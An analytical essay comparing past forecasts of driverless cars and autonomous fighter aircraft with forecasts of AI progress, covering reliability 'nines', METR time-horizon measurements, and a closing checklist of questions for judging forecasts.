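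Elon Musk told an Air Force audience in early 2020 that "the fighter jet era has passed". This was literally false, and if it was a prediction, it can't be proved wrong because he gave no date. He also wrote that the F-35 would have no chance against a drone controlled remotely by a person, with software assisting its manoeuvres, according to Slashdot's *Could an AI-Powered Drone Defeat a Human Pilot?* That is a different aircraft from the "locally autonomous" drones he had praised in the speech.

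In a reply published by Air Force Times, Douglas Birkey, executive director of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, predicted that crewed fighters would remain the basis of air superiority for decades, with autonomous aircraft eventually joining them as partners. The Air Force's present plans fit that forecast. Birkey considered driving far simpler than air combat because cars move in two dimensions among people who follow known laws. Since Teslas on Autopilot were still crashing, he thought software was a long way from being able to dogfight, but Falco won its five fights that August.

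Byrnes and Birkey disagreed on most points, but both ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Byrnes assumed that a machine that could do what only elite pilots can do could easily do the rest. Birkey thought machines could not be close to flying like an elite pilot if they still couldn't reliably do what most adults can. The driving forecasters made an error similar to Byrnes's when they saw cars handle ordinary traffic and expected them to handle all other driving soon after.

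The Air Force Research Laboratory set July 2021 as the date for its contest between an autonomous aircraft and a crewed fighter, and DARPA first flew such a contest 26 months after that date. Most driving forecasts missed by more, and Mark Esper's later forecast of a real-world contest in 2024 came true early. These air combat forecasts were about tests, which organisers can simplify until they are feasible, whereas most driving forecasts were about products.

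### How long each stage took

The table lists the first demonstration, the first real use and wide use separately. For cars, wide use means use in fifty of the hundred largest American cities, the threshold in one of Rodney Brooks's forecasts. For fighters, it means several hundred aircraft in service.

| | First demonstration | First real use in a narrow operating domain | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
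| Driverless cars | 1986 on a road; 2007 in mock city traffic | 2020, taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix | Not reached; Waymo serves about 15 metropolitan areas |
| Dogfighting software | 1970s in a simulator; 2022 in a real jet | Not reached | Not reached |
| Uncrewed fighters beyond visual range | 2025, missile hits on target drones | No publicly known combat use | Not reached; the US Air Force aims for 500 by 2032 |

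The dates in the first column depend most on definitions. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the demonstrations go back to 1986, when a Carnegie Mellon University truck drove itself on roads. Waymo's first driverless taxi service came 34 years after that, 13 years after DARPA's Urban Challenge, and about six years after Karpathy had a faultless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014.

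Missile shots raise the same problem. According to The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026), no uncrewed aircraft is known to have fired an air-to-air missile before Turkey's Kizilelma did on 30 November 2025. Yet Byrnes mentions in a note that an American Predator drone fired a Stinger missile at an Iraqi fighter in 2002 and missed. A person was flying the Predator remotely, so the Kizilelma's shot can still count as a first, but only among more autonomous aircraft.

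Someone who doesn't count cars with remote assistance would say that driverless taxis have not reached the stage in the second column. It is clearer that fighters have not. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reported that the Air Force's June order covered software as well as aircraft. But *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* (Harper, 2026) reported that in October officials were still in the early stages of planning how to maintain the drones once they entered service.

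Cars took 13 years to get from the Urban Challenge to real use. The same lag would bring autonomous fighters into real use in 2033 if counted from Falco's win in 2020, or in 2038 if counted from Centaur's flight against a crewed Gripen in 2025. The 2025 flight is the closer equivalent to the Urban Challenge, because Falco did not have to sense its opponent. The Air Force's target of 500 drones by 2032 allows only seven years from that flight, which may be feasible because a person will approve the use of weapons. Both the 2033 and 2038 dates are weak predictions, because they rest on a single lag from another field.

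### The march of nines

Karpathy attributes the long wait for driverless cars to what he calls a "march of nines" in reliability. A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, which is enough for a demonstration, and one that works 99 per cent of the time has two. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, and Karpathy says each takes the same amount of work.

If F is the share of attempts that fail, the number of nines is −log₁₀ F. Suppose each takes two years:

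years needed = 2 × (−log₁₀ F)

A task that needs 90 per cent reliability has F = 0.1 and can be automated after two years. A task that needs 99.9999 per cent has F = 0.000001 and takes twelve years. Someone who sees an impressive demonstration in the second year has ten more years to wait, even though progress continues at the same rate.

Mistakes about the pace also matter more for the harder task. If each nine really takes three years, the first task is one year late and the second is six years late. A forecaster could therefore seem much more accurate in one field than in another despite being equally wrong about the speed of progress in both.

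The number of nines depends on what counts as an attempt. A car that fails once in a million miles has six nines per mile but only five per ten-mile trip. A forecast that a car will be "99.99 per cent reliable" therefore means little without a unit, such as a mile or a trip. By the rule applied earlier to Junior's race, a faultless ten-mile ride like Karpathy's would show only that the car fails less often than about once every three miles.

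The same arithmetic applies to a fighter. In the earlier example of a drone tracking 100 aircraft, reducing misidentifications from 2 per cent to about one in 1,100 is a 22-fold cut, or 1.3 nines. At two years per nine, that would take less than three years. Measuring the error rate may be harder, because an air force at peace cannot observe how often the software would misidentify aircraft in a war.

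Karpathy's rule is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. He recalled that Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months, but said he did not know the exact number. Even if that pace was steady, each nine probably took more effort than the last, because Tesla's fleet and computing power were growing.

Even with a long tail of rare situations, the work needed for each further tenfold cut in crashes can shrink or grow, depending on how common those situations are. In the earlier example with 1,000 kinds of dangerous situation, the first cut takes 473 fixes, the second 455 and the third only 65, although the rarer situations take longer to find. If the frequencies instead fall with the square of the rank, the three cuts take 6, 51 and 321 fixes.

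Performance can also get worse. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally after an update meant to prevent it, and on freeways the fleet encountered closed lanes and handled them badly. Each extension of the operating domain can bring new kinds of failure. A company's reliability figures may therefore stay flat while its software improves, because the company keeps using it in harder conditions.

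### METR's comparison across fields

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has published one of the few attempts to compare progress in driving with progress in other areas. It uses the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. A system with a two-hour horizon might finish such tasks in minutes, because the two hours describe how difficult the tasks are.

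*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon for software and research tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended the comparison to other benchmarks, using published scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people.

| Field | Time for the horizon to double | Time for a tenfold gain, at that rate |
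|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 20 months |
| Tesla's driver assistance | About 20 months | About 5.5 years |

Systems that operate a computer through its screen had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than those in the first row, but their horizons were growing about as fast. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

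The driving figures come from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with data from two tracking apps. METR took the average distance between disengagements, when the driver takes over or the system switches off, and gave city and highway miles equal weight. It converted distance into time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. An hour without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements come at a constant average rate of one every k minutes, the chance of driving t minutes without one is e^(−t/k), which falls to one half when t = k × ln 2. A system that averages 100 minutes between disengagements thus has a horizon of about 69 minutes.

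At 5.5 years per tenfold gain, the ten-year wait in the earlier example becomes nearly 28 years. But this rate is a poor estimate for driverless cars in general. Tesla owners may switch the system on only where they expect it to work well, and some take over when nothing is wrong. METR considered it a bigger problem that Waymo, which was probably far ahead of Tesla, did not publish the necessary data.

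Another weakness of the comparison, and a more important one for forecasting, is that driving was the only field METR measured in real use. The others were benchmarks, which are easier to improve on because they are easy to run and score. Driving may have improved more slowly in the table because it is a slow field, or because everything improves more slowly outside a benchmark. Falco won easily in a simulator but was roughly evenly matched in real jets, which suggests how large the second effect could be.

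METR has since updated the software figures but not the driving ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, but of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR measured human completion times for only 5 and estimated the rest. A commentary on the update, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short for the best models.

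A 50 per cent success rate would be useless in a taxi, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. In METR's fitted curves for software, the odds of failure rise by a factor of about 1.8, on average, each time a task doubles in length. Raising the success rate from 50 to 80 per cent means cutting the odds of failure by a factor of four, which requires a task about five times shorter. Kwa, West and colleagues found the same fivefold ratio in their data. On the same curves, 99 per cent success requires a task about 200 times shorter, so a model with a 16-hour horizon would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about five minutes.

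That last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It does expect such a horizon to grow at a similar rate. If it does, and horizons double every four months, each extra nine would take about 15 months. This resembles Karpathy's rule but does not independently support it, because under the curve METR uses, each nine always takes the same time when growth is steady.

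### Whether driving is a good precedent for AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to learn to use a new technology and adopt it slowly where mistakes are costly. Driving fits this account well. Even after Waymo's cars could complete most trips, the company needed years of testing, as well as permits, depots and remote staff, before it could offer a large service. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expected human and organisational change to do more to set the pace of AI's effects.

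The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster change because AI could automate the research that improves AI. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought systems able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed down. On this view, driving is a poor precedent because a better self-driving car does not help to design the next one.

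Unlike the driving forecasts, recent forecasts of AI's software skills have been too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made predictions for 2026 when the longest measured horizon was about five hours and the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. About a month later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Lowering them further just because driverless cars came late would have made them less accurate.

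Karpathy thinks much of the lesson does carry over. In his view, a mistake in important software can be as serious as a crash, because it might expose the personal data of millions of people. Patel replied that driverless cars had taken so long partly because developers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, whereas general AI models now come with both. Putting a model into a new job would then be like taking a driverless car to a new city, which is hard but does not take a decade. Karpathy doubted that models generalise so well. Waymo's expansion from three cities to about 15 in two years supports Patel's point about new cities, although its trouble with closed lanes shows that even a mature system can fail at something most drivers can handle.

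The effect of supervision also carries over. A programmer who corrects an AI system's work all day may find it extremely useful but learn little about what would happen if nobody checked it. Tesla owners were in the same position. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* gives unreliability as one reason systems that can do hour-long tasks on a benchmark have not automated much shorter jobs.

The largest difference between writing software and driving is that code can often be tested and rewritten before anyone relies on it, while a car cannot undo a collision. Suppose a program writes correct code 90 per cent of the time, its attempts are independent, and a test detects every error. The chance that six attempts all fail is 0.1 to the sixth power, or one in a million. Allowing up to six attempts therefore raises the success rate to 99.9999 per cent, without the ten years of extra work in Karpathy's example.

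Both assumptions are too generous. If the test misses one faulty result in a hundred, about 0.11 per cent of the code it accepts will be wrong, however many attempts the program makes, so the test limits reliability to roughly three nines. The attempts are also not independent. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where repetition would help.

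AI research has two further advantages over driving. An AI company can use a new system internally without asking a regulator, and a research program, like a cheap drone and unlike a taxi, can tolerate frequent failures. It may still be valuable if nine experiments out of ten fail and the tenth leads to a discovery. But some research questions have no quick test. An experiment may take weeks, or a wrong result may look right and mislead researchers who build on it. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

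The driving record therefore gives little reason to doubt rapid progress in the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but much better reason to expect delay in jobs where an unsupervised mistake harms someone before anyone notices. The two camps partly disagree about how much of AI research a computer can check, and driving data cannot settle this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Andrej Karpathy*, calling it "rather unlikely" that progress would soon stall and leave AI a normal technology. But use can lag even while capabilities improve, as it did with driverless cars, which kept getting better during the years when people mocked them for being late.

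### Questions to ask of a forecast

- Does the date refer to a test, a limited service or general use? Esper promised a test and was early. John Zimmer promised that driverless cars would give most of Lyft's rides by 2021, and they still do not.
- What would prove the forecast wrong? *Nightfall* allowed up to 30 years, and Musk gave the end of the fighter jet no date at all.
- What did the demonstration provide that real use will not? DARPA's jet knew where its opponent was because the opponent kept transmitting its position.
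- How many more tenfold cuts in failures does the job require, and how long did the last one take? Karpathy thought driverless cars were very close after one perfect ride in about 2014.
- Who catches the mistakes now, and will that person still be there? Tesla's owners prevented crashes that its driverless taxis must avoid by themselves.
- Can the system check its work and try again before a mistake does harm? A programmer can run a test, but Uber's car in Tempe had only one chance to brake for Elaine Herzberg.
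- Will anyone be trying to make it fail? KataGo seemed unbeatable until researchers trained a program to look for its weaknesses.
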